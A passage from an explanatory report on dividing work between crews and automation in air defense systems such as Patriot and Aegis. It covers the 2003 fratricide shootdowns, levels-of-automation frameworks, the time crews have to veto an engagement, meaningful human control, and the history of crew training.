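The nuclear experiments suggest that a well-trained crew may cope with an unexpected event, however much the computer is doing, when the software works properly. A stuck valve in a nuclear plant is comparable to an attacker doing something unexpected. Software that labels a Tornado aircraft as a missile is more like a procedure system that recommends the wrong step, which the nuclear crews apparently never faced.

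The laboratory evidence doesn't match the 2003 accidents exactly either. The recovery scores in the meta-analysis come from complete breakdowns, when people knew they had to take over. Patriot kept running with no sign that it was wrong, so the crews had to notice the problem before they could recover from it, which should be harder, if anything. They also had to take over only the judgment about what the track was, rather than do the whole job by hand.

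If the boundary at action selection is real, semi-automatic mode may give less protection than it seems to, because the computer has already selected the action and the crew can authorize it without comparing the tracks or identifying them.

The closest simulator evidence comes from pilots. In *Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014), a computer located and identified targets while the pilot controlled weapon release. Pilots responded faster on a monitoring task with this arrangement than under full automation. This supports leaving the last step to a person, but it concerns how well pilots monitored while the system was working, not how well they took over from it. No public experiment seems to have had trained air defense crews take over from automatic engagement after varying how much the machine did beforehand.

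Better displays might reduce the harm automation does to operators' understanding. NASA slides recommend transparency, which means showing operators what the automation is doing and why. Onnasch's team looked for this benefit across their experiments and didn't find it, but they had too few studies to rule it out.

The most direct evidence of lost skill among Patriot officers is the Army's 2003 lessons-learned briefing, which Government Executive obtained. According to the briefing, tactical control officers had trained mainly to deal with ballistic missiles for 12 years, and some of the skills they needed for situation awareness had "atrophied". The briefing stressed that the officers also had to keep track of friendly and enemy aircraft.

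The briefing described this loss but gave no measurements of it, and it came out after the accidents, when people were looking for explanations. It is also unclear how much automation contributed to the loss. Officers who train for one kind of target will get worse at the others even if they do everything by hand. Automatic mode probably made the narrow training easier to accept, because the system kept classifying aircraft whether or not anyone on the crew could.

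Most individual operators may never have had the skill that "atrophied." An officer who joined a battery in 2000 had never learned to follow all the air traffic. Hawley reports that Army personnel practices move operators out of these jobs before they become truly proficient, so it was mainly the branch as a whole that lost the skill, as people who had it moved on. By 2003, refresher training would not have been enough for many crews, because they would have had to learn the skill from the beginning.

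The briefing's remedy was to operate the systems manually. It also urged the Army to avoid "autonomous fire units", which in air defense usually means batteries cut off from headquarters, like the one that shot down the Tornado. Manual operation would give officers regular practice with aircraft, but it would also slow the ballistic missile engagements that the Army had spent those 12 years preparing them for.

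## How should work be divided between crew and computer?

A crew and a computer can share an engagement in many ways other than the manual and automatic operation that the Army's briefing contrasted. Engineers call the choice of who does what "function allocation". Psychologists have advised them on it since 1951, mostly drawing on work with machines other than air defense systems.

### The Fitts list

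*Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System* (Fitts, Henneman and colleagues, 1951) sets out a long research program on air traffic control. The Air Navigation Development Board, which worked with the Air Force, the Navy and the civil aviation authority, funded the work. It had close military ties, since Fitts, the editor, had led the first human engineering group in the US armed forces and two of his nine coauthors worked in Air Force laboratories. But the team studied how to land airliners safely and quickly, and took no evidence from air defense crews.

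The report is famous for a comparison that people now call the Fitts list.

| People were better at | Machines were better at |
|---|---|
| Detecting very faint light or sound | Responding quickly and applying great force smoothly |
| Perceiving patterns | Repetitive, routine work |
| Improvising and adapting procedures | Storing information briefly, then erasing it completely |
| Storing a great deal for years and recalling the relevant part | Deductive reasoning, including calculation |
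| Inductive reasoning, from cases to a general principle | Doing many things at once |
| Exercising judgment | |

Fitts and colleagues limited their comparison of people and machines to "present-day machines" and admitted that some of it was little better than informed opinion. Parts of it are now out of date. For example, their list favored people for recognizing patterns, but Patriot's computer classifies tracks by their pattern of speed, height and course. The list also favored people for judgment, which has held up better because somebody still has to decide what an unanswered radio call means.

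The chapter around the list is more useful for air defense than the list. It describes four possible systems: a fully automatic one, an automatic one with a human monitor, a semi-automatic one in which people perform certain critical functions, and one that people run with the help of good displays and computers. Fitts and colleagues worried most about the human monitor. Citing Mackworth's experiments, they argued that inactive people become bored and inattentive, and that nobody can take over in an emergency without having followed the air traffic beforehand. They also expected pilots who relied on the autopilot to lose some of their skill at flying by hand. They made these predictions decades before the experiments on out-of-the-loop operators.

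One proposal for air traffic control was to have machines monitor people, rather than people monitor machines. A controller would direct the traffic, and the equipment would prevent the controller from assigning two aircraft to the same block of space. An air defense version might let the crew choose targets while the computer blocked any shot at an aircraft in a safe return corridor. That could work against aircraft, but the crew would be too slow for a salvo of ballistic missiles.

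Morris Viteles, who chaired the sponsoring committee, warned in the foreword that readers might dispute the claim about monitors. Fitts and colleagues listed the claim as a hypothesis to test.

They also wrote that when work is divided among people, the best-informed person should usually decide and should be close to the source of the information. This is hard to apply to Patriot because the battery has the radar data, while headquarters is more likely to know which friendly aircraft are due.

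### The operator as an amplifier

Franklin Taylor of the Naval Research Laboratory was one of the experts who read drafts of the 1951 report. He and a colleague soon proposed a much narrower job for people. Birmingham and Taylor (1954) argued in *A Design Philosophy for Man-Machine Control Systems* that operators become more precise and consistent as their task gets simpler, and that designers should therefore arrange the machinery so that the operator "need act only as a simple amplifier".

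An amplifier produces an output in proportion to its input. Suppose an operator turns a handle to keep a sight on a moving target. With a crude mechanism, the operator must estimate the target's speed, predict its position and allow for the lag in the equipment. A better mechanism does all of that, and the operator only has to turn the handle in proportion to the error on the display.

This advice is good for steering and tracking, but Birmingham and Taylor claimed it only "for short periods of activity". An air defense watch lasts for hours, and the simplest possible task may also be the dullest. Fitts and colleagues had wanted operators to have active, interesting work for this reason. An operator who acts only as an amplifier also can't help identify whose aircraft has been detected.

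In 1963 the psychologist Nehemiah Jordan objected to comparing people with machines at all, because a designer who does so has to describe human abilities in the terms engineers use for machines. Once an ability is described precisely enough, an engineer can usually build a device that does the job better. For example, a designer could replace an operator who acts only as an amplifier with an actual amplifier. Jordan thought people and machines were complementary, and that designers should ask how the two could do a task together.

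Thomas Gordon, a reviewer of the 1951 report, had raised a related worry, that human engineers would come to think about people only as machines. Jordan's objection is logically sound and doesn't depend on evidence from any particular system. It gives a designer less guidance, though, because someone who accepts that crew and computer are complementary still has to decide which of them labels the track.

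### The tasks left over

Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 paper *Ironies of Automation* describes how automatic systems affect the people who work with them. It draws mainly on industrial process control, such as running chemical plants, with some examples from aviation.

Her argument starts with a designer who regards operators as unreliable and wants to remove them from the system. But the designer can make mistakes too, which cause new problems. The designer also can't work out how to automate everything, so the operators are left with an arbitrary collection of tasks that nobody planned as a job. These usually include monitoring the automatic system and taking over when it fails.

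Monitoring an automated system and taking over from it are both hard for people to do well. People's vigilance is limited, and an operator who takes over may need more skill than usual because something unusual has gone wrong. The first operators of an automated plant may manage because they used to run it by hand, but their successors won't have that experience. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automatic systems, which rarely need anyone to intervene, may need the most investment in training.

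She also saw a problem with asking people to check a computer's decisions. If engineers gave the decision to a computer because it can weigh more information faster than a person, the person can't repeat the reasoning in time. The operator can only judge whether the result looks acceptable. A Patriot operator who has seconds to approve an engagement is in the same position.

Hawley makes much the same complaint about "residual functions", the tasks that automation leaves to people. He writes that most automated systems still leave some, and that today's systems sit on a "dangerous middle ground" because they are too unreliable to run alone and too automatic for people to supervise well. He expects accidents like those of 2003 to remain possible as long as that is true.

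Neither Bainbridge nor Fitts studied air defense, so Patriot is a reasonably independent test of their warnings. The test isn't fully independent, because Hawley already knew the research on automation when he interpreted the accidents.

### Ten levels, from the sea floor

The best-known scale of automation comes from *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a review of the remote control of undersea vehicles and their mechanical arms. Sheridan and Verplank worked at MIT under a Navy contract, and the Office of Naval Research was sponsoring Sheridan's work on supervisory control, according to a Naval Ocean Systems Center report on one such arm.

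An experimental arm in Sheridan's laboratory shows what he had in mind. An operator could record a few positions and commands for taking a nut off a bolt, then press a single button to make the computer repeat the job. The operator could take back control at any moment by pulling the control stick. If the arm dropped the nut, the operator could usually try again, which an air defense crew can't do after hitting the wrong aircraft.

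Sheridan and Verplank proposed levels of automation to counter the popular idea that a system was either automated or not, according to Sheridan's later book *Modeling Human–System Interaction*. The table paraphrases the version that became standard in 2000.

| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no help |
| 2 | Offers a complete set of options |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few |
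| 4 | Suggests one option |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves |
| 6 | Gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only if asked |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if it decides to |
| 10 | Decides everything and ignores the person |

In the 1978 wording of level 6, the computer told the person its choice in plenty of time to stop it. The later wording specifies only a limited time, which matters for weapons because a six-second veto window and a six-minute one both count as level 6.

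The scale appeared just as the armed forces were automating a great deal. A National Academies review of research needs cites a 1979 count of 70 automated or computer-aided systems at the concept stage in the Army alone.

### Four stages

A single level can't describe a system that automates some parts of a task much more than others. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) therefore divided the task into four kinds of function, each of which can have its own level:

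- acquiring information, as when a radar detects an object and follows it;
- analyzing information, as when software classifies the object or predicts its path;
- selecting a decision or action, such as whether to engage;
- carrying out the action.

Under this scheme, a designer could automate the first two heavily and leave the third to a person. Parasuraman and colleagues offered the model as an objective basis for deciding what to automate and how much. A designer would propose a level of automation for each function and assess its effect on the operator's workload, awareness, complacency and skill, then consider how reliable the automation was and how much harm a wrong action could do. Parasuraman and colleagues also stressed that automation changes what people do and can create new work in coordinating with the machine.

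The model was general, but its distinction between analysis and decision has some support from an air defense task. In 1990, Crocoll and Coury had people identify aircraft in a simulation with an aid that supplied information about the aircraft, a recommendation or both. When the aid was wrong, performance fell most among people who had received only its recommendation. This fits the TADMUS designers' preference for showing facts over commands, although a laboratory identification task differs greatly from work in a combat information center.

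### Patriot on both scales

Patriot's semi-automatic mode is at level 5 on the ten-level scale and its automatic mode is at level 6, yet Hawley describes the difference between them as a discontinuity. The scale measures the formal rule for dividing work between crew and computer, not how much the crew's job changes.

Automatic mode stays at level 6 only if someone can use the veto. If nobody is at the console, it operates at level 7 or above, regardless of how the manual classifies it. Hawley similarly says that an automated system operated by a poorly trained crew is a "de facto fully automated system".

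Placing the two modes on the four-stage model gives a more useful picture. The placements are approximate because the stages overlap in practice.

| Stage | Semi-automatic mode | Automatic mode |
|---|---|---|
| Acquiring information | High: the radar searches and tracks | The same |
| Analyzing information | High: the computer classifies the track, and people add outside information | The same, if people have time to add anything |
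| Selecting a decision | Middle: the computer recommends and an operator decides | High: the computer decides, subject to a veto |
| Carrying it out | Computer launches and guides the missile after approval | Computer launches and guides the missile without approval |

The first two rows are almost identical. Switching to semi-automatic mode puts a person back into the decision, but they still start from the computer's label. Both shootdowns in 2003 began with false labels, which the mode switch would not have prevented. A crew in semi-automatic mode would have had a better chance of catching them, but only if it had another way to identify the track.

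The lower rows show why Hawley calls automatic mode "mostly an all-or-none operating mode". A single switch gives the computer both the decision to fire and the launch, for every track in the chosen class. The crew can then veto a shot, but has few decision leverage points for steering the engagement logic. More of these points might let the crew shape what the computer does as well as watch for its mistakes. For example, the crew could require a second sensor to confirm a missile before the computer fires at it, or exempt everything in a return corridor for the next ten minutes.

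More leverage points would also give the crew more to understand, which is already a problem with the doctrine statements on Aegis ships.

In 2003, Patriot's commanders improvised a way for people to intervene before a launch by putting the launchers on standby. This seemed to move the system from level 6 on the ten-level scale, where the computer acts unless a person vetoes it, back to level 5, where it acts only if a person approves. But the scale is based on the assumption that people know when they are approving something, and in Hawley's account the tactical director then approved a shot without realizing it.

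### What Patriot inherited from Safeguard

Hawley traces the crew's small role in automatic mode to Patriot's history; none of the theories of function allocation explains it. He says the logic came from Safeguard, the anti-missile system built for nuclear war, and that Patriot got an automatic mode because that logic was available and because some Cold War situations might have required it.

This history rests largely on what one of the contractor's engineers told Hawley, so it can't show how much of the logic Patriot's designers copied and how much they rewrote. If it is broadly right, the designers took over a division of work for automatic mode that suited another weapon, along with that weapon's software, rather than basing the division on a study of what a Patriot crew could do.

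Hawley thinks military procurement makes the division of work between crew and computer hard to change. The Defense Department usually writes detailed requirements, then goes through development, testing and fielding in a fixed order, a process he calls an "irreversible waterfall". By the time operators discover that their share of the work is impractical, the requirements behind it are years old.

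### Are levels any use to a designer?

In 2012 a Defense Science Board task force told the Pentagon to stop trying to define levels of autonomy, because levels draw attention to the computer and away from how it works with its operators. The task force was separate from the one that had reviewed Patriot, and it was mainly concerned with unmanned vehicles. The cover letter to its report, *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems*, says that the value of such systems lies in extending and complementing human ability, not in replacing people directly, which is close to what Jordan had argued.

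The Defense Science Board proposed a framework for deciding which mental tasks to delegate to people and which to computers, and for making the drawbacks of each choice visible. Designers using it would consider how control is spread across an organization, how the work changes over the course of a mission, and what they give up in one respect to gain in another. Bornstein's *DoD Autonomy Roadmap* (2015) still presented this framework to industry as the one the department should adopt.

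The first of these views would help with Patriot because the ten-level scale assumes one human and one computer, while a Patriot engagement involves a battery, a battalion and an Air Force authority. A shot that needs approval from headquarters may be at level 5 for headquarters but leave the battery crew with nothing to decide.

*The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"*, which the report prompted Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues to write, argues against treating autonomy as one quantity that a machine has more or less of. It separates a machine's ability to do a job without help from its freedom to act without permission. Over Iraq, Patriot in automatic mode had a great deal of freedom to act but too little ability to tell aircraft from missiles. A single scale of autonomy hides that mismatch, which arguably made the system dangerous.

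Some of the same researchers developed an alternative called coactive design. The designer takes each small part of a task and asks who could do it, who could help, and what the two would need from each other. Each side must be able to see what the other is doing, predict what it will do next, and influence it. For Patriot's classification of tracks, this would mean showing the crew the measurements behind a label and letting them correct it. The requirement that each side can influence the other is close to Hawley's leverage points. However, coactive design grew mainly out of work with robots, and it may be harder to use when a decision takes ten seconds.

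Sheridan replies to the critics that he and Verplank never intended the levels as design guidance. That is a fair defense of the 1978 report, but other people did use the levels that way. The FAA's *Automation* (2003), a chapter of the agency's human factors design standard, includes a scale of levels among its requirements. Sheridan also coauthored the 2000 model, which was presented as a way to help designers choose levels of automation.

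Levels of automation are more defensible as a research tool. An experimenter testing whether more automation harms recovery from a failure must be able to say which of two conditions is more automated. The 2014 meta-analysis of that trade-off depended on such a ranking. Researchers debated the usefulness of levels in a special issue of the *Journal of Cognitive Engineering and Decision Making*. EE World's *Researchers challenge the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles* reports that the issue opened with a paper by David Kaber on the assumptions behind these frameworks. In the same issue, Endsley argued that the level of automation remains an important design choice.

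The two sides are partly discussing different uses of a ranking. Engineers can use a ranking to predict which of two designs operators will have more trouble taking over from, but not to decide what to put on the screen or where to let the crew intervene. Patriot's designers needed help with those decisions.

### Changing the division during a watch

The division of work that is best on a quiet night may be wrong during a missile salvo. In adjustable automation, the operator changes the division as conditions change. Patriot is crudely adjustable, since crews can choose a mode and restrict automatic firing to one class of target. In adaptive automation, the computer helps decide when to change it, for example by taking over tasks when the operator falls behind.

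One difficulty is deciding how much authority the computer should have over changes in the division of work. *The Effects of Levels of Invocation Authority on Adaptive Automation*, a North Carolina State University study, compared a computer that suggested changes with one that imposed them, at each of the four stages. A suggestion leaves the operator in charge, but considering it adds work for someone already overloaded. The hypothesis was that imposed changes would suit analysis and decision making, while suggested changes would suit acquiring information and carrying out actions.

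In later experiments by Kaber and his colleagues, people doing a simplified air traffic control task coped better when automation that switched on and off gathered information or carried out actions than when it analyzed information or made decisions. If that holds for air defense, the hardest task to hand back and forth between crew and computer is judging what a track is.

An adaptive Patriot might switch itself to automatic firing when it detected many incoming missiles. But the computer would be counting tracks that it had itself labeled as missiles, so interference that produced false missile tracks could both trigger the switch and give the system targets to fire at. The crew would also have to notice that the mode had changed.

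## Is there time for a meaningful human veto?

A veto gives a crew control only if they have time to use it. Training and equipment affect how quickly people decide, but the target's speed and the distance at which the radar first detects it limit the time they have.

### Working out the window

The engagement time window is the interval between the first moment at which a crew could engage a target and the last moment at which firing is still useful. For a missile flying just above the sea, the window opens late because the curve of the Earth hides the missile from the ship. If the radar is h₁ meters above the water and the missile h₂ meters, the radar can first see the missile at a distance, in kilometers, of about:

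d = 4.12 × (√h₁ + √h₂)

The 4.12 allows for the atmosphere, which bends radar waves slightly downward. A radar at a height of 20 m can detect a missile flying at 5 m up to about 27.6 km away.

Suppose the ship has to hit the missile 10 km away, and its interceptor averages 1,000 m/s, so it takes ten seconds to get there. A missile flying at 280 m/s, a little below the speed of sound, takes 63 seconds to fly from the horizon to the 10 km point, so the crew must fire within about 53 seconds of first seeing it. If the missile flies at 850 m/s, they have about 11 seconds.

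The crew doesn't get all of that time. Suppose the radar takes four seconds to confirm the track, the equipment takes three to query IFF and label it, and the launcher takes two to respond. Those nine seconds leave the crew about 44 seconds against the slower missile and less than two against the faster one.

The same calculation works for a battery on land. *Leveraging Artificial Intelligence (AI) for Air and Missile Defense (AMD)* (Jones, Kress and colleagues, 2020), a Naval Postgraduate School project, lists open-source figures of 100 km for the range of Patriot's radar, 20 km for the range of its PAC-3 interceptor and about 1,390 m/s for the interceptor's speed. The table uses these figures, the paper's speeds for two missiles and an assumed speed for the aircraft. All the inputs are illustrative, and the table assumes that each target flies straight at the defender.

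| Target | Speed (m/s) | Radar first sees it at (km) | Interception at (km) | Window (seconds) | Left for the crew (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slower sea-skimming missile | 280 | 27.6 | 10 | 53 | 44 |
| Faster sea-skimming missile | 850 | 27.6 | 10 | 11 | 2 |
| Aircraft approaching Patriot | 250 | 100 | 20 | 306 | 297 |
| Iranian Khalij Fars ballistic missile | 1,029 | 100 | 20 | 63 | 54 |
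| Chinese DF-17 hypersonic missile | 3,430 | 100 | 20 | 9 | 0 |

A crew has about five minutes to decide about the aircraft, less than one minute for the Iranian missile and none for the DF-17. Information from elsewhere can add a lot of time. A radar on an aircraft at 3,000 m could detect the sea-skimming missile from about 235 km, four minutes before the missile, flying at 850 m/s, crosses the ship's horizon. The ship might not be able to fire yet, but its crew could use those minutes to identify the track.

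A crew can also have much less time than the engagement geometry allows, because they can't start deciding until they know there is a decision to make. Because the Tornado was an aircraft, the Patriot crew should have had minutes. But the missile symbol appeared only as the Tornado descended, which left them a minute at most.

### Has anyone timed the people?

Jones and colleagues also simulated how automation might speed up an engagement. They divided the "kill chain", the sequence from finding a target to destroying it, into 17 steps and ran each version of their model 1,000 times.

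In the easiest scenario, an approaching drone gave the defenders 58.65 minutes, and people working without automation always finished in time. A faster missile gave them 9.72 minutes. Jones and colleagues first set each step's level of automation by how risky they thought it was to leave to a computer, and the defenders lost every time. The defenders won every time after the team increased the automation of six steps, including the two it had rated riskiest to automate (checking how close friendly forces were and choosing how to attack). In the hardest scenario, a DF-17 missile gave the defenders 1.51 minutes, and a fully automatic system won 83.5% of the runs.

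These results rest on assumed human speeds, not measured ones. Jones and colleagues divided the 58.65 minutes that the drone allowed by 17 and assumed that a person needs the resulting 3.45 minutes for each step, so the simulated people could hardly have failed. They derived the computer's speed of about five seconds a step from the 1.51 minutes in the same way. The model also assumed perfect detection and perfect interceptors, and every target was a real attacker, so a human check could only waste time. It allowed about six seconds in all for sensors, networks and weapons, which is too little time for most interceptors to reach their target.

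Jones and colleagues acknowledged that they lacked performance data and recommended studying how long people actually take. Their model still illustrates how leaving the riskiest steps to people may use up most of the available time, which puts designers under pressure to automate those steps when threats get faster.

Ling Rothrock, an industrial engineer at Penn State, developed a way to compare operators' actions with the time available for them. Bolton, Campbell and colleagues (2004), in *TASP*, describe a simplified Aegis simulator that he helped build, in which three people share the work of identifying aircraft and defending a ship. The software works out when each action is appropriate and checks whether anyone takes it in time.

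In one example, an operator has to warn any hostile aircraft that comes within 50 nautical miles. A warning between 50 and 40 miles is on time, and a later one is late. If the aircraft approaches at 480 knots, the operator has 75 seconds to give the warning on time. A warning before 50 miles counts as early if the aircraft eventually comes that close and as a false alarm if it never does. The operator can't know which it will be when giving the warning, because that depends on what the pilot does next.

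Bolton and colleagues applied the same method to teamwork, and *Time windows-based team performance measures* (2007) later developed this work further. If the team leader misidentifies a track, a time window opens in which either teammate can correct the mistake. This is close to a veto, except that the teammates are correcting a person rather than an automated system.

The windows are deliberately "independent of actual human capabilities", so an open window means only that the situation allowed an action, whether or not a person could have managed it. To find out whether crews can veto in time, an experimenter could add wrong engagements to an exercise and count how many the crew stopped before the window closed. The Aegis simulator was simple enough for college students, so their scores would be weak evidence of how a trained crew would perform. There seem to be no public scores of this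 kind for Patriot or Aegis operators.

### Authorizing, stopping and aborting

People use "veto" loosely for three different powers. One is the power to authorize a shot. Nothing launches until the crew acts, and they can use the whole engagement window to decide, but if they take too long, the attacker gets through.

A crew that can only stop a launch must do so between the computer's decision and the launch. This interval can be far shorter than the launch window, because the computer may fire as soon as it is ready. A designer could make the computer wait until the last useful moment, but that leaves less time for a second attempt.

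Suppose the ship needs five seconds after a miss to launch another interceptor at the slower sea-skimming missile. It can make three attempts before the missile gets within 10 km if the computer fires at once, two if the crew has 25 seconds to object, and one if the crew has all 44 seconds. If each interceptor has an independent 70% chance of hitting, the ship's chance of success falls from about 97% to 91% and then to 70%. The ship could wait and fire three interceptors together, but that would use up missiles it might not have needed.

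A crew that can abort an interceptor in flight gets about 10 more seconds in the ship example and 14 in the Patriot one. But an abort is useful mainly if the crew learns something after the launch. The track's label might change as the aircraft turns, or another unit might report that the aircraft is friendly. Without new information, the crew would have to reverse its decision for reasons it had already overlooked or rejected.

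The power to abort can also make the crew look more responsible than they were. The Army board based its case for reprimanding the tactical director in the F/A-18 shootdown on this power. In principle he had a last chance to save the aircraft, but in Hawley's account he hadn't meant to fire.

### What a veto needs besides time

To catch an error, the crew need several things at once:

- enough time to notice the problem, decide and act before the launch or the impact;
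- information that doesn't come from the same source as the machine's mistake;
- an understanding of how the system reaches its decisions, where it tends to go wrong and what it will do next;
- the authority to stop it, without expecting punishment for a reasonable decision that turns out badly.

Time, information, authority and understanding don't substitute for one another. The captain of Vincennes had about four minutes, and his air-threat officer's console showed the correct altitude, but nobody used it. The crew that shot down the Tornado had the authority to hold fire but little independent information about the track. The tactical director in the F/A-18 case didn't understand what his order would do, and more time might not have helped if he saw no reason to question it.

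Punishment matters because a veto can also be a mistake. Stopping a correct engagement may let a missile hit the people the battery is protecting. Suppose a crew stops 80% of wrong engagements but also 5% of right ones. If 18 of every 100 engagements are wrong, as in Iraq, the veto prevents about 14 wrong engagements and blocks about four right ones. If only one in 100 is wrong, as might happen in a heavy missile attack, it prevents less than one wrong engagement and blocks about five right ones. The same crew should therefore use the veto freely in the first case and hardly at all in the second. An operator who expects a reprimand for only one kind of mistake will lean toward making the other, whatever the situation.

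Understanding depends largely on training, which is why Hawley remarked that an inadequately trained crew makes a system in effect fully automatic. Operators who can't tell when the computer is wrong tend to approve whatever it recommends or leave it alone, so the result is much the same as if they weren't there. Hawley's remark is slightly overstated, since an untrained crew can also delay a necessary shot or veto a good one.

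Hawley says he is no longer sure what adequate training for this job would mean. In his experience, officials considered the system to be under human control as long as there was a "warm body" at the console. He thinks it is unreasonable to expect people to supervise a complex automated system reliably.

### When the Air Force took the decision away

After the F/A-18 shootdown in 2003, Patriot units could fire only with the Air Force's approval. The Air Force was much better placed than an isolated battery to know where friendly aircraft were, so its approval could add independent information that the battery lacked. The requirement also meant that a mistaken order or a misunderstood switch at the battalion should no longer be enough to launch a missile.

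Hawley points out that the difficulty was time. He doesn't give figures for how long approval took, but the earlier example shows why it could be too slow for a ballistic missile. The crew had 54 seconds against the Iranian missile. If a request has to pass from the battery through the battalion to the Air Force and back, it takes four messages. At ten seconds each, they leave 14 seconds for everyone involved to understand the track and decide.

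Whether the restriction was a bad choice depends on what the Air Force expected Iraq to do. Accepting some risk from missiles could have been reasonable if few were left to stop and thousands of friendly flights were still to come, but disastrous if a large salvo was on the way. No more missiles came, but that was luck and doesn't show that the procedure would have worked.

The Air Force could have reduced the delay by authorizing some shots in advance, for example against any ballistic missile that a second source had confirmed. It would then have been approving a kind of target instead of a particular track.

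### Is the control only nominal?

In *Meaning-less Human Control*, Bode and Watts (2021) argue that human control over specific targeting decisions in air defense has often become meaningless. The systems are too fast, complex and demanding for operators to deliberate properly. Over decades, armed forces have also automated one task after another, leaving operators a small but "impossibly complex" role. Bode and Watts worry that armed forces have come to accept this as normal without openly deciding that it should be.

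Bode and Watts name three conditions for meaningful control. Operators must understand how the system selects targets, including its known weaknesses; they must understand the situation; and they must be able to scrutinize the machine's decisions without trusting it too much. Operators should also be able to abort an attack. Bode and Watts consider training necessary but say that even rigorous training has limits.

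Bode and Watts draw their evidence from their catalogue of 28 systems and from cases in which air defenses shot down the wrong aircraft. Besides Vincennes and Patriot, they examine the loss of Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 over Ukraine in 2014 and of Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 near Tehran in 2020. These cases show that having a person at the controls doesn't prevent such accidents. They can't show how often operators fail, because the cases in which a crew correctly stops a shot may never appear in a public report. Bode and Watts published the report with Drone Wars UK, a campaigning organization, and support new international law on autonomous weapons. This doesn't weaken their argument about reaction times, because anyone can check it.

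Some systems leave no time for deliberation. The Dutch-designed Goalkeeper is a rapid-firing gun that protects a ship from missiles at a range of up to 2 km. It can automatically search for a target, destroy it and choose the next one. Open sources collected by Watts and Bode put its response time at five to six seconds. A missile at 850 m/s covers the last 2 km in 2.4 seconds, so nobody could usefully consider each burst. If every shot had to meet the three conditions, the ship would probably have to do without its last defense against such a missile.

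### Deciding beforehand

Someone still decides to switch Goalkeeper on. The case for automatic defense is that people can use their judgment at that stage, when they have time to consult intelligence, look up flight routes and ask for advice. A captain who has an hour to plan which targets the ship should engage automatically may decide better than one who has ten seconds during an alarm.

Aegis doctrine statements let a commander limit automatic fire by place and time as well as by type of target. Patriot engaged nine ballistic missiles in about 30 days. If its crews had been able to switch to automatic mode for only ten minutes around each engagement, the system would have been on automatic for 90 minutes, or about 0.2% of the month. Friendly aircraft would have been exposed to the system's mistakes for far less time, even if crews were no quicker at spotting those mistakes.

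This would require a reliable warning from a source other than the battery's own radar. Otherwise the crew could switch to automatic mode because of a false track like the one in the F/A-18 case, and the computer could then fire at that track.

A zone closed to friendly aircraft has a similar weakness. The rule would keep almost all flights out of danger, but an aircraft with battle damage or an electrical failure is more likely than others both to stray into the zone and to have a dead transponder. The rule would therefore fail for the aircraft that most needed somebody to make an exception.

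Bode and Watts hold that humans must have real control at the moment of use, and that decisions made during research and development are no substitute. A captain's choice of zone an hour before an attack falls between the two. Unlike a programmer working years earlier, the captain knows the area and the current traffic, but not which aircraft will trigger the rule. The choice is easiest to justify when little can change between the decision and the shot, as when a ship alone in the open ocean switches on its guns after detecting a missile launch. It is much harder to justify where airliners and friendly aircraft come and go all day.

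Deciding early removes the shortage of time, but the people who set the rules still need good information and need to understand how the system will apply the rules. The criteria that labeled the Tornado as a missile were set in advance, and McCarthy pointed out that headquarters could have sent the battery narrower ones before that night.

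## What can training and crew practice achieve?

Crew members must already know the system and one another's jobs well to use a ten-second veto or to write sensible firing rules an hour beforehand. Since 1952, when the RAND Corporation built a mock radar station in Santa Monica, California, researchers have been testing how far practice can improve air defense crews.

### RAND's simulated direction center

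Early in the Cold War, the Air Force ran a network of direction centers, where crews tracked aircraft by radar and sent fighters to intercept suspicious ones. The equipment was excellent, but the centers performed worse than expected, which suggested a problem with how people used it. RAND set up its Systems Research Laboratory in 1951 to investigate. According to *The Story of SDD* (Marzocco, 1956), an internal RAND history, the staff copied the direction center at Tacoma, Washington, and parts of three early warning stations that worked with it. Mock radar scopes showed air traffic that IBM machines had computed beforehand.

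Twenty-eight college students ran the station from February to June 1952. Air Force crews then took part in three more experiments, and RAND filmed the last one, which had a crew of 40 (Chapman and Weiner, 1955, *Cogwheel*). In the 1953 experiment, the crew worked eight hours a day for about five weeks while the researchers kept making the problems harder. Marzocco writes that this practice taught the crew to handle problems that would otherwise have been impossible.

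Robert Chapman, one of the laboratory's psychologists, reported that crews increased the load they could carry "several fold". *Simulation in RAND's System Research Laboratory* (Chapman, 1957) attributes the increase to crews learning which information mattered and finding shortcuts for processing it. For example, a crew might stop plotting every airliner on a familiar route and save its attention for aircraft it couldn't explain. Chapman thought they learned because they practiced under realistic conditions and found out how well they had done.

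That explanation is plausible, but in Chapman's account every crew had the practice, the realism and the feedback, so the experiments can't show how much each contributed. *Simulating Systems Expertise*, a historical study of the laboratory, reports that the psychologists had to intervene constantly to keep the simulation going. Some of the crews' progress may therefore have depended on choices the experimenters made along the way.

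Learning to drop unimportant work is also risky, because a crew learns what is unimportant from its exercises. Patriot crews before 2003 trained mainly against ballistic missiles, so they had little reason to get better at following friendly aircraft. RAND's traffic was limited in another way, because the researchers had computed it in advance and the aircraft mostly behaved the same whatever the crew did. That is enough to test how many tracks a crew can handle, but it can't teach an officer much about warning an aircraft and judging its response.

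The Air Force was impressed and paid RAND to turn the experiments into a System Training Program. A machine read simulated radar blips from film and displayed them on a station's real scopes, so the crew could practice at its own consoles and get the results as a team immediately afterward. The first station received the program in August 1954. The equipment failed its first field test but passed another a year later, and by May 1956 seven air divisions were getting two new practice problems a month, based on local air traffic. Marzocco says the program was clearly working, but his evidence is mostly that the generals who watched it recognized its importance. A comparison of trained and untrained stations would have been much stronger evidence.

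### Training Navy teams for stress

The Navy took up the subject again with TADMUS. Many of the program's team experiments used a six-station simulator that engineers had converted from an antisubmarine trainer for use in air defense. *Decision Making Evaluation Facility for Tactical Teams* (Hutchins and Duffy, 1992) describes the simulator.

In stress exposure training, people learn how stress affects them and practice ways of managing it, then use those skills in increasingly stressful scenarios. McCarthy, Johnston and Paris, in *Toward Development of a Tactical Decision Making Under Stress Integrated Trainer*, give the example of a combat systems coordinator whose ship loses its data link. In one version, the coordinator shouts at teammates until everyone is upset and nobody knows what to do. In the other, the coordinator relaxes tense muscles, asks the team what has happened, learns that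 the link's frequency has changed and restores the link.

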